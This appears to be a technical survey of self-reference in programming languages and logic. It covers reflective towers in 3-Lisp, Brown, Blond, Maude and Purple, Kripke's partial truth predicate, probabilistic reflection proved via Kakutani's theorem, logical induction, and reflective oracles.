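An ordinary procedure can only return a value to whatever called it, so other languages need a built-in command to do otherwise. In 3-Lisp, users can write such commands in a line or two, and can even define "if". A reflective procedure can also alter the environment or the continuation before it resumes the program. A debugger could use this to correct a variable in a suspended procedure and let the program continue.

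A reflective procedure receives a description of the program as it was one step earlier, when the program called the procedure. Smith doubts that any process could think about itself at the instant of thinking. In this respect the tower resembles a stack of theories, except that each level has the whole language and the tower has no top.

The description is also selective. Smith considered four degrees of access and chose one that gives programs access to their environment and continuation but not to all of their memory. Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, adds that the 3-Lisp interpreter does not describe error handling or input and output. Even environments belong to one theory of how Lisp works, and a reflective Lisp built on another theory might not have them.

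The interpreter's code does not show how basic operations such as addition work either. To add two numbers for level 0, level 1 applies its own +, which level 2 carries out by applying its own +, and so on up the tower. In practice the underlying machine does the sum, so addition is part of the kernel that Maes says must stay fixed.

3-Lisp also cannot make statements. A program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but it cannot assert that x is 3. Smith therefore calls the language procedurally reflective rather than fully reflective.

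### Running an infinite tower on a finite machine

No machine can run infinitely many interpreters, but nearly all the levels of the tower do the same thing. Des Rivières calls a level boring if it processes only the interpreter's standard code. The *degree of introspection* of a program is the smallest number m such that every level above m is boring. A normal program has degree 1, because level 1 processes the user's code and the levels above it process only the interpreter's standard code. A program that calls quit has degree 2, because the body of quit is user code that runs at level 1, so level 2 must process it.

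Let G be an implementation that can run any program of degree 1. Building G is fairly easy, because 3-Lisp without user-defined reflective procedures is much like other Lisps. To run a program of degree 2, G runs a copy of the written interpreter, which counts as a program of degree 1, and the copy runs the program. A program of degree n needs n − 1 copies, so any finite degree needs only a finite number of levels. If the degree is infinite, the computation may never finish, and des Rivières considers this as acceptable as a procedure that calls itself forever.

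We do not need to know the degree beforehand. G can begin as if the degree were 1, and if it reaches something it cannot handle, it can start again with another copy in between. A better method is to work out what state the missing copy would have reached by now and continue from there. This is feasible because the missing copy would have been running known code on a known program.

The implementation must also move back down the tower. The interpreter's own code calls reflective procedures, so according to Smith an implementation that only moved up would move up about half a dozen times in every later operation. To prevent this, he marks the environment and continuation that a reflective procedure receives. When the interpreter gets a marked item back, the implementation can drop a level and run the computation directly again. It records the level it left in case it has to return.

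Dropping a level is safe only if the user's code has left nothing at that level that will take effect later. Des Rivières compares such leftovers to time bombs and thinks they would, in general, be very hard to detect. 3-Lisp's interpreter is simple enough for the method to work, and he and Smith published an efficient version in 1984.

### Describing the tower without assuming reflection

Some earlier accounts of the reflective tower were circular because they used a reflective language to explain reflection. Others only listed the steps of an implementation. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) gave a mathematical definition that avoids both problems.

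The standard way to define a programming language mathematically is with a function that takes an expression, an environment and a continuation, and gives the result. Wand and Friedman add a fourth input, the *metacontinuation*, which represents all the interpreters above the current one. It works like a list: the first item is the continuation waiting one level up, the second is the one waiting two levels up, and so on. Moving through the tower then takes only two operations:

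- To move up, we turn the current environment and continuation into data for the reflective procedure. We then take the first continuation off the list and run the procedure's body with it.
- To move down, we put the current continuation at the front of the list and start a new interpreter with whatever expression, environment and continuation the program supplies.

At the start, the list contains one loop for each level, which reads expressions, evaluates them and prints the results. If κₙ is the loop for level n, we can define the tower by

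tower(n) = κₙ followed by tower(n + 1).

This is ordinary recursion, like the definition of the factorial, and it doesn't refer to its own text. A computer has to compute only as much of the list as the program uses.

Wand and Friedman's language, Brown, lets a user move up the tower by exiting one interpreter at a time. Typing (exit 'foo) at level 0 ends the level-0 interpreter, and the loop at level 1 then prints foo and waits for input. Another exit leads to level 2, and so on without limit.

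Continuations behave unexpectedly in Brown. Suppose a program captures the continuation k of the level-0 loop and then evaluates (cons (k '2) (k '3)), where cons makes a pair. In most Lisps, calling k discards whatever else the program was doing, so this would print 2 and never build the pair. Brown also prints 2 and returns to the level-0 loop, but the unfinished pair remains one level up. If the user now exits with foo, foo becomes the first half of the pair, and Brown evaluates (k '3), which prints 3 and starts the loop again. If the user then exits with bar, the pair is complete and Brown prints (foo . bar).

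Olivier Danvy and Karoline Malmkjær call continuations of this kind "pushy", and the usual kind "jumpy", in *Intensions and Extensions in a Reflective Tower* (1988). Whereas Wand and Friedman define the two operations and get a tower as a result, Danvy and Malmkjær start with an infinite tower in which every level has its own semantics, and work out how neighbouring levels must be related. This justifies the metacontinuation instead of postulating it. In their language, Blond, the metacontinuation stores an environment as well as a continuation for each level.

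### A universal theory in Maude

The programming language Maude obtains a tower from a theorem of logic. A Maude program is a theory in rewriting logic, which consists of equations and of rules for turning one term into another. For example, a theory R might have the single rule heads → tails. Manuel Clavel and José Meseguer showed in the 1990s that there is a universal theory U, with finitely many equations and rules, that can simulate every finite theory of this kind. Writing an overline for a description of a theory or a term, we have

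R proves t → t′ if and only if U proves ⟨R̄, t̄⟩ → ⟨R̄, t̄′⟩.

So U can derive a description of tails from descriptions of heads and R. Since U is finite, it can take the place of R. U then simulates U simulating R, and we can repeat this as often as we like.

Simulating one step of R takes many steps of U, and each further level multiplies the work. Maude therefore has built-in functions that take the description of a theory, run the theory directly on the underlying system, and return a description of the result.

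Maude's tower has a much clearer foundation than 3-Lisp's but a weaker causal connection. A Maude program can change a rule in its own description and run the changed version, but the program itself continues to follow its original rules, as the universal machine does.

### The loss of program equivalences

A reflective procedure receives the text of its arguments, so it can treat 2 + 3 differently from 5. Mitchell Wand's *The Theory of Fexprs Is Trivial* (1998) is about how this affects which pieces of code are equivalent, meaning that either can replace the other in any program without changing the outcome. "Fexpr" is an old Lisp term for a procedure that receives its arguments unevaluated. Wand took a very small language, the lambda calculus, and added a way for programs to examine program text. In the resulting language, two pieces of code are equivalent only if they are identical apart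 from the names of their bound variables, as f(x) = x and f(y) = y are.

In 3-Lisp, renaming a variable can change a program's output. Smith gives an example of a reflective procedure that returns its environment. The output begins with the names and values of the variables, x with 3 and y with 4, so renaming x changes the output.

This matters in practice because compilers replace code with equivalent code to make programs faster, and programmers do so to make code tidier. Wand's result implies that no such replacement is safe in every possible program.

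Wand's definition of equivalence requires two expressions to behave the same in every program that could surround them, including programs that examine their structure. We seldom need equivalence that strong. If we know that no reflective procedure ever receives a given piece of code or its environment, we can safely replace 2 + 3 with 5 in that code. But to establish this, we may have to inspect the whole program, and someone writing a library does not know which programs will use it.

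John Shutt, who designed the language Kernel around procedures that receive unevaluated arguments, argued instead in his 2010 doctoral thesis that the collapse comes from the way Wand's calculus treats evaluation. Shutt's calculus has a separate notation for evaluating an expression in an environment. The text (+ 2 3) is then data and differs from 5, but the *evaluation* of (+ 2 3) equals 5, and no procedure can turn an evaluation back into text. Many of the usual equations therefore still hold. Shutt's approach helps more with reasoning about computations than with reasoning about source code, because a compiler still has to find out which pieces of text the program will evaluate.

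### The cost of each level

Interpreting a program is slower than running it directly, typically by orders of magnitude according to des Rivières, and the slowdown multiplies with each level. If each level made a program ten times slower, three extra levels would make it a thousand times slower. Moving back down as soon as possible avoids most of this slowdown for programs that reflect only occasionally. It helps much less with a program that permanently replaces part of its interpreter.

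Nada Amin and Tiark Rompf address that case in *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (2018). Much of an interpreter's work depends only on the program's text. Each time it runs x + 1, for example, it has to recognize a sum and find where x is stored before adding. A compiler does the first two steps once, in advance, and outputs only the instruction to add. Amin and Rompf write interpreters that can do either job. Their operations run when given actual values and generate more code when given pieces of code. If we stack such interpreters and give the bottom one a program without its input, all the interpretation happens during compilation. The final code contains nothing from the levels in between, however many there were, and the method still works if some of them have unusual rules.

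Their language Purple extends this to a conceptually infinite tower whose interpreters a program can change while it runs. Purple compiles a function under the rules in force at the time. A later change to the rules affects the function only after the program recompiles it. Compilation therefore adds speed but loosens the causal connection, because the compiled code may still follow an earlier version of the description.

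### The lack of a logical account

In 1982 Smith had no mathematical account of reflection and listed finding one as an open problem. He doubted that standard results about fixed points would help, because ordinary recursion stays on one level, whereas every step up the tower turns use into mention. Wand and Friedman showed that a fixed point can define the tower. But the fixed point defines only the list of continuations, and they still had to specify separately how to convert environments and continuations into data and back.

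Kavvos complains that the reflective tower still lacks a logical account. The second recursion theorem has a counterpart in logic. By contrast, the definitions of two Lisp dialects, Brown and Blond, specify precisely what each dialect does but give no general principle of reasoning behind them.

Maude partly answers the complaint because its tower follows from a theorem about a logic, but it lacks the causal connection that Smith asked for. Kavvos answers with a typed language in which □A is the type of program texts that produce a result of type A. A plan that uses a program's own text to produce an A has the type □A → A, and the second recursion theorem becomes the rule that such a plan yields a program of type A. This rule has the same form as Löb's theorem. Running a program text always gives a plan of type □A → A, so every type has a program, though that program may just run forever.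 The corresponding principle would make a theory inconsistent, but it is acceptable in a programming language. The language also lets us simplify code everywhere except inside quoted text, so 2 + 3 remains interchangeable with 5 in ordinary code.

This language gives programs access to their text, but not to the environment and continuation of the current run, which 3-Lisp was designed to expose. In 1990 Timothy Griffin showed that typed operators for capturing a continuation correspond to principles of classical logic. His result does not cover program text or levels of interpretation, so it does not by itself give the tower the logic that Kavvos finds missing.

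## The view that answers about oneself may be partial or probabilistic

The liar sentence leads to a contradiction only if negation changes every value a sentence can have. But negation leaves a missing truth value missing and a probability of ½ unchanged. A language that gives up some definite answers can therefore keep the diagonal lemma and still describe its own truths or probabilities.

### Kripke's partial truth predicate

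Tarski's hierarchy of languages does not fit the way people use the word "true", as the philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975). Suppose John Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. In the hierarchy, a sentence can discuss the truth only of sentences at lower levels, so the two statements can't both be about each other. Yet we can often work out their truth values. If Dean has said something else true about Watergate, then Nixon's statement is false. If all Nixon's other statements about Watergate are false too, then Dean's is true.

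Kripke uses a single truth predicate, Tr(x), which may be true of some sentences, false of others and undefined for the rest. The rules for compound sentences come from the logician Stephen Kleene:

- ¬φ is true if φ is false, false if φ is true, and otherwise undefined.
- φ ∨ ψ is true if at least one half is true, false if both are false, and otherwise undefined.
- "There is an x such that φ(x)" is true if φ is true of something, false if φ is false of everything, and otherwise undefined.

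At stage 0, Tr is undefined for every sentence, but we can evaluate sentences that do not contain it. At stage 1, Tr is true of the sentences that were true at stage 0 and false of those that were false. This lets us evaluate more sentences, which we use to extend Tr again at stage 2, and so on. In the table, L is the liar sentence, and a dash means a sentence has no value.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
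|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | true | true | true | true |
| A: Tr(⌜0 = 0⌝) | – | true | true | true |
| B: Tr(⌜A⌝) | – | – | true | true |
| ¬Tr(⌜B⌝) | – | – | – | false |
| L: ¬Tr(⌜L⌝) | – | – | – | – |
| L ∨ 0 = 0 | true | true | true | true |

Once a sentence is true or false, it stays that way. Kleene's rules never make a sentence true or false *because* some part of it is undefined, so filling a gap cannot change an earlier value. Stage ω combines all the finite stages. The sentence "everything in the sequence 0 = 0, A, B, … is true" gets its value there, and the construction then continues with stage ω + 1.

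Eventually a stage adds nothing new, because there are only so many sentences to evaluate. At that stage, which Kripke calls a fixed point, Tr is true of exactly the true sentences and false of exactly the false ones, so the language contains its own truth predicate. For arithmetic, the construction stops at the first ordinal that has no computable description, and no program can list the sentences it makes true.

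The liar sentence L never gets a value. For L to have a value at some stage, Tr(⌜L⌝) must have one at that stage, which requires L to have had a value earlier, so L can't get a value for the first time at any stage. L is still undefined if the construction starts with another interpretation of Tr. At any fixed point, L and Tr(⌜L⌝) have the same status, and since L is the negation of Tr(⌜L⌝), both must be undefined.

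Like the liar, "This sentence is true" gets no value in Kripke's construction. But if we start with Tr already true or false of it, it keeps that value. Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence as one that has no value at any fixed point, so the liar is paradoxical and this sentence is not.

Whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on the facts. "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false" is an ordinary claim. But suppose it is the only thing Jones says about Watergate, and that Nixon's assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, apart from one: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Jones's claim is then true if and only if it is false. Kripke concludes that we cannot find the paradoxical sentences by inspecting their wording.

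The partial predicate weakens logic because it leaves L ∨ ¬L undefined. Kripke's construction also works with a rule from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which counts a sentence as true if it comes out true however we fill the gaps. Under this rule, L ∨ ¬L is true even though neither L nor ¬L is.

A more serious limit is that the language cannot express the fact that the liar sentence L is not true at the fixed point. The sentence that would express this, ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), is L itself, which has no value. If we made Tr false of every sentence without a value, L would be true but Tr would be false of it, so Tr would no longer be the language's truth predicate. Kripke accepts that we need a second language to describe the first, and writes that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

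Wintein (2011), in *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate*, specifies conditions under which a language can contain a predicate true of exactly its ungrounded sentences, those to which Kripke's construction gives no value. The conditions must rule out the sentence "This sentence is false or ungrounded", because if it were false or ungrounded, it would be true, and if it were true, it would be false or ungrounded.

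### Probabilities for claims about probabilities

Assigning a probability to a claim is more informative than leaving it without a truth value. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, about a theory that assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calls the result a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

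Let T be a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic, and add to its language a symbol Pr for the probability of a sentence. Let P be the function that assigns the actual probabilities. P is *coherent* if we can distribute a total weight of 1 over models, which are ways of interpreting the language, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. We also require P to give probability 1 to everything that T proves. Sentences that T proves equivalent therefore have the same probability.

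Ideally, P would know its own values exactly: if P(φ) = p, then P would give probability 1 to the sentence Pr(⌜φ⌝) = p. To see why this is impossible, take a sentence H such that T proves

H ↔ Pr(⌜H⌝) < ½.

If P(H) is below ½, which is what H states, then P assigns probability 1 to that fact, so P(H) = 1. If P(H) is ½ or more, P assigns probability 1 to that instead, so P(H) = 0. Both cases are contradictory.

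The draft therefore allows an arbitrarily small error. Its reflection scheme says that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The scheme also implies a converse. If P assigns positive probability to a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If P(φ) were outside that interval, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜φ⌝) being outside it too.

We can now work out the probability of H:

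1. Suppose P(H) < ½. The scheme with a = −1 and b = ½ gives P(Pr(⌜H⌝) < ½) = 1. But H is equivalent to Pr(⌜H⌝) < ½, so P(H) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(H) > ½. The scheme with a = ½ and b = 2 gives P(Pr(⌜H⌝) > ½) = 1. So P(H) = 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. Therefore, P(H) = ½.

The last case involves no contradiction, because any open interval around ½ contains numbers on both sides of it. P assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜H⌝) being between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but probability ½ to its being below ½. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a post introducing the draft, describes the same situation for a threshold of 30 percent. There, the sentence and the claim that its probability is very slightly under 0.3 both have a 30 percent probability.

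### How Kakutani's theorem gives existence

This calculation shows what P must do with H if P exists. To prove that some P satisfies the scheme for all sentences at once, the draft uses a fixed-point theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941:

*Let A be a non-empty, compact, convex set in Euclidean space, and let f assign to each point x of A a non-empty convex subset f(x) of A. If f has a closed graph, then some point x of A belongs to f(x).*

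In Euclidean space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, and convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. f has a closed graph if y belongs to f(x) whenever points x₁, x₂, … approach x and points y₁, y₂, …, chosen from f(x₁), f(x₂), …, approach y.

The sentence H is a simple example. Let A be the interval from 0 to 1, and let p be a proposed probability for H. If p < ½, then H is true, so f(p) contains only 1. If p > ½, then H is false, so f(p) contains only 0. The closed-graph condition requires f(½) to contain both 0 and 1, and convexity requires it to contain everything in between, including ½, so ½ is a fixed point. If we allowed only one value at p = ½, the graph would jump from 1 to 0, and f might have no fixed point.

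In the full scheme, each point assigns a probability to every sentence. The space of these points has infinitely many dimensions, so the proof requires a later extension of Kakutani's theorem.

1. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to T. It is not empty, because T has a model. It is convex, because an average of coherent assignments is coherent, and it is also compact.
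2. For each P in A, let R be the set of all sentences a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b for which a < P(φ) < b. Let f(P) be the set of all assignments in A that give probability 1 to every sentence in R.
3. f(P) is not empty. T's own axioms do not mention Pr, so we can take a model of T and give Pr the values of P in it. f(P) is also convex.
4. f has a closed graph. Suppose P₁, P₂, … approach P, and a < P(φ) < b. From some point on, Pₙ(φ) also lies between a and b, so the assignments in f(Pₙ) are certain that Pr(⌜φ⌝) does too. Any limit of such assignments is equally certain.
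5. By the theorem, some P belongs to f(P). This P satisfies the reflection scheme.

Step 4 explains why the scheme uses < instead of ≤. The values Pₙ(φ) can approach a from below without reaching it, so their limit P(φ) can lie in a closed interval that contains none of them. Kakutani's theorem also implies the existence of reflective oracles, which apply a similar idea to machines.

### Defects of the construction

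The proof shows that P exists but gives no way to find it, and no program can compute such a P if T contains PA. Suppose a program assigned every sentence a number, with theorems of PA above ½ and sentences that PA disproves below ½. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "the program assigns this sentence at most ½". If the program assigns it more than ½, PA can verify this and so disproves the sentence, which means the number should have been below ½. If the program assigns it ½ or less, PA can verify this too and so proves the sentence, which means the number should have been above ½.

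The small errors also mean that some models contain infinitesimals. For every ordinary whole number n, P assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜H⌝) being greater than ½ − 1/n, but it assigns probability ½ to Pr(⌜H⌝) being less than ½. So in some models Pr(⌜H⌝) is less than ½ by a positive amount smaller than every 1/n, and no ordinary number is that small.

P can assign probability 1 to a false claim about itself. Let K be a sentence equivalent to Pr(⌜K⌝) < 1. If P(K) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜K⌝) < 1 and hence to K, a contradiction. So P(K) = 1. But then P also assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜K⌝) < 1, which understates P(K) by an infinitesimal amount.

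P satisfies the reflection scheme but cannot assign probability 1 to the claim that it does. If it assigned probability 1 to both that claim and the claim that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, one could derive Pr(⌜K⌝) = 1 from Pr(⌜K⌝) < 1 within P. According to a reply to Yudkowsky's post, P assigns probability 0 to the general statement of the scheme, although each instance is true and has probability 1. This defect matters most if the aim is a system that endorses its own way of reasoning.

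Another reply notes that the axioms of T are not allowed to contain Pr, so if T is PA, for example, it lacks induction for formulas that contain Pr. The reply proposes a stronger condition on T that would allow such axioms, and a response from the draft's side said this looked workable.

Other constructions avoid some of these difficulties by changing what the language can express. In Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory of truth, the liar sentence L alternates between true and false over a sequence of stages. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018) assign probabilities that track how often a sentence is true in such sequences. They look for probabilities on which φ is exactly as likely as Tr(⌜φ⌝). Since L is equivalent to ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), this gives P(L) = 1 − P(L), so P(L) = ½. The condition can be exact because it concerns truth, whereas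 Christiano and his co-authors wanted a language that could also express statements about its own probabilities.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* applies Kripke's construction to a probability predicate. Some claims about probability then have no truth value, so the language may specify only that the probability of a sentence lies between 0 and 1.

### Logical induction

It is also unrealistic to require a reasoner's probabilities to be coherent. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, this follows from the laws of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of those laws must be certain of the digit without calculating it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes a reasoner whose probabilities improve over time and become coherent only in the limit.

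"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1, at which anyone may buy or sell. Meanwhile, a separate deductive process slowly lists theorems.

Suppose a slow program outputs a single number, and shares in "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" each cost 80 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.60 and will pay out at most $1. If the reasoner makes this mistake for infinitely many programs, the trader's profits have no limit. To prevent this, the prices of such pairs must eventually add up to no more than about $1, even before anyone has run the programs.

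A trader is a strategy for buying and selling that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices. On each day, we calculate what its shares and cash would be worth under every assignment of truth values that is logically consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, across all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

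Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can generate such prices. Each day it combines all the traders considered so far into one, limiting how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. A share's price should rise if the combined trader would buy it and fall if the combined trader would sell it. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the special case of Kakutani's in which every f(x) is a single point, guarantees that there are prices that need no further adjustment.

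### What a logical inductor knows about itself

A logical inductor's prices are computed by an algorithm, so arithmetic sentences can describe them, and traders can bet on those sentences. Suppose the price of φ today is 0.5, but shares in the sentence "φ's price today is between 0.4 and 0.6" are cheap. A trader can buy those shares and wait for the deductive process to confirm the sentence. The logical inductor therefore learns to give true claims of this kind about its current prices a probability close to 1, and false ones a probability close to 0. It may be unsure when a price is very near one end of the stated interval, but the margin within which this can happen shrinks to zero over time.

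It handles liar-like sentences in the same way. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence such that

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(⌜χₙ⌝) < ½.

If the price of χₙ were 0.4 on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could keep buying for 40 cents shares that are worth $1. If the price were 0.6, a trader could profit by selling. The price must therefore approach ½. If it is 0.4999, χₙ is still true, but a trader cannot take full advantage of this, because it would have to switch from buying to selling exactly at ½, and its orders must change continuously with the price.

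This resembles the result for H, but needs no infinitesimals. Each χₙ concerns one price on one day and is either true or false. The reasoner is uncertain about χₙ on day n because it has not yet worked out whether its own price is above or below ½.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices. Today's price for φ is approximately the inductor's current expected value for the price on any given later day. Conditional on that later price exceeding 0.9, the inductor's current probability for φ is at least about 0.9. As with the other properties, these approximations become accurate only in the long run.

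This trust is compatible with Löb's theorem because it concerns probabilities rather than proofs. If the deductive process lists the theorems of PA, the reasoner becomes increasingly confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction of length at most f(n), where f can be any computable function. But the probability it assigns to Con(PA) approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because even in the limit a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that the theory does not prove. Whether an agent could rely on this kind of trust when approving a successor is a separate question.

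### Computing cost and later work

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It searches for each day's prices by brute force and must consider every consistent assignment of truth values to the sentences that traders have bet on, a number that can double with each additional sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account theoretically interesting but impractical.

Even with a faster algorithm, we would not know in general when the prices are reliable, because the final probabilities are only limit-computable. We can compute better and better guesses but cannot always tell when a guess is close enough. For PA, the price of every theorem approaches 1 and the price of every sentence that PA disproves approaches 0. If we could calculate, for any given sentence, a day by which its price was within ¼ of its limit, we could write a program that separates the theorems from the disproved sentences.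 The diagonal argument about P showed that no such program exists.

Logical induction also does not specify what an agent should do, or even which sentences it should think about. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still listed combining logic and probability among the major open problems for agents inside their own world. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a long series of choices, and competing hypotheses recommend options and predict rewards. The agent has to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those whose recommendations earn the predicted rewards. It then learns to value a bet on a hard-to-calculate digit of π as it would a random lottery.

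## Reflective oracles: machines that predict machines like themselves

No program that always finishes can correctly predict the output of every program. Suppose P takes the text of any program and, after a finite time, outputs 0 or 1 as its prediction of that program's output. By the second recursion theorem, some program runs P on its own text and outputs the opposite digit, so P's prediction for that program is wrong.

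A universal machine can predict a program's output by running it, but if the program never stops, the machine never stops either. This causes trouble when programs predict each other. Suppose program A outputs whatever it predicts program B will output, and B outputs the opposite of what it predicts A will output. If each predicts by running the other, neither ever stops. And no pair of outputs would make both predictions correct.

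A machine with a halting oracle can predict all ordinary machines, but the same diagonal argument as before shows that it still cannot predict every machine that uses the oracle.

Letting the programs use randomness does not solve the problem either. Suppose P reported the exact probability that a program outputs 1. A contrary program could output 0 if P reports more than ½ for it, and 1 otherwise. Its true probability of outputting 1 would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so P would again be wrong. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solved the problem by letting the predictor's answers be random.

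### Queries and the reflectivity condition

The machines in this section are Turing machines that can also flip coins and consult an oracle O. For such a machine M, an input x and a rational number p from 0 to 1, the query (M, x, p) is the question of whether M outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, possibly at random, and O(M, x, p) is the probability that it answers 1. Separate calls are independent, even if they repeat the same query.

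O is a *reflective oracle* if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, then O answers 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, then O answers 0 with certainty.

The probabilities are those that M has when it runs with O itself. The definition is therefore a consistency test for a given oracle, and it does not provide a way to find one that passes.

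If M always halts with output 0 or 1, the conditions leave the answer open only when p is exactly the probability that M outputs 1. If M may run forever, they leave a whole interval open. Take a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts:

| Threshold p | Answer |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 |
| From 0.3 to 0.5 | Either, possibly at random |
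| Above 0.5 | 0 |

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) allows random answers anywhere in this interval. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition. The interval must contain a single crossover value q such that the oracle answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above it, so the oracle can randomize only at q. We use the stricter definition from here on, except where noted.

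### The machine that does the opposite

Let C be a machine that queries the oracle on whether C itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs the opposite of the result. If the oracle returns 1 with probability r, C outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

1. If r is less than ½, C outputs 1 with probability greater than ½. The oracle must then answer 1 with certainty, so r = 1, which is a contradiction.
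2. If r is greater than ½, C outputs 1 with probability less than ½. The oracle must then answer 0 with certainty, so r = 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. Therefore, r = ½. C outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that threshold the conditions allow any answer.

The oracle must still answer 1 at the threshold 0.49 and 0 at the threshold 0.51, so other machines can use it to estimate C's probability as accurately as they like.

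The oracle's random answers can have probabilities other than ½. If C queries the oracle with the threshold 0.3 instead, then by the same reasoning C outputs 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7. The probabilities can also be irrational. Suppose C queries the oracle twice with the threshold ½ and outputs 1 only when both answers are 0. If r is the probability that the oracle answers 1, then (1 − r)² = ½, so r = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

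### Why reflective oracles exist

There are infinitely many contrary machines, and they can also query the oracle about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can answer all their queries consistently. We count the contents of a machine's tape as part of the machine, so the input x is part of M, and each step of a computation turns one machine into another.

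1. *The points.* A point consists of two tables. For each query, the first table gives a proposed probability query(M, p) that the oracle answers 1. For each machine, the second gives a proposed probability eval(M) that M outputs 1. The set of all these points is convex and compact.
2. *Revising the first table.* The function f assigns to each point a set of revised points. The revised query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p. If eval(M) = p, it can be anything from 0 to 1.
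3. *Revising the second table.* The revised eval(M) depends on M's next step. If M halts with output 1 or 0, it is that number, and if M halts with any other output, it can be anything from 0 to 1. If M turns into N, it is eval(N). If M flips a coin, it is the average of eval for the two possible next machines, weighted by the coin's probabilities. If M consults the oracle, it is a similar average, weighted by the first table's probabilities for the two answers.
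4. *Convexity.* The rules either fix an entry or let it range over an interval, so f always gives a non-empty convex set.
5. *Closed graph.* The averages in step 3 change continuously with the tables. If a sequence of points approaches a limit with eval(M) > p, then eval(M) > p from some stage on. The revised query(M, p) is 1 from that stage on, and therefore also in the limit. The case eval(M) < p is similar.
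6. *The fixed point.* By Kakutani's theorem, some point is one of its own revisions. We let its first table define the oracle O.
7. *Checking the second table.* By induction on n, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within n steps. Letting n grow gives

P(M outputs 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

8. *Reflectivity.* If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then eval(M) > p, so O answers 1. If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then eval(M) < p, so O answers 0.

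For the machine C, step 3 gives eval(C) = 1 − query(C, ½), and the only values that survive revision are ½ and ½.

### Completing machines that do not halt

If a machine M stays in the same configuration forever, each step leads back to M, so the fixed point requires only that eval(M) = eval(M), which is true for any value. Different reflective oracles can therefore give M different crossover values.

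More generally, the crossover value q, or eval(M), divides the probability that M never gives an output between the outputs 1 and 0. In the earlier example, M outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5. If q is 0.45, the oracle treats M as if it output 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.55. These two probabilities, called the *completion* of M, add up to 1, and neither is lower than M's actual probability for that output.

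Another machine can find q by binary search:

1. It asks about the threshold ½. The answer is 0, so q is between 0 and ½.
2. It asks about ¼. The answer is 1, so q is between ¼ and ½.
3. It asks about ⅜. The answer is 1, so q is between ⅜ and ½.

Each question halves the interval, so ten questions give q to within about a thousandth. If one of the questions is about q itself, the answer may be random, but q is an endpoint of the remaining interval either way. The search never runs M, so it works whether or not M halts.

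We can also build a machine that outputs 1 with probability exactly q and halts with probability 1. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while it narrows down q. It stops as soon as it can determine which is smaller, and outputs 1 if the random number is below q and 0 if it is above. Every completed machine is therefore equivalent to a machine that halts with probability 1 and uses the same oracle.

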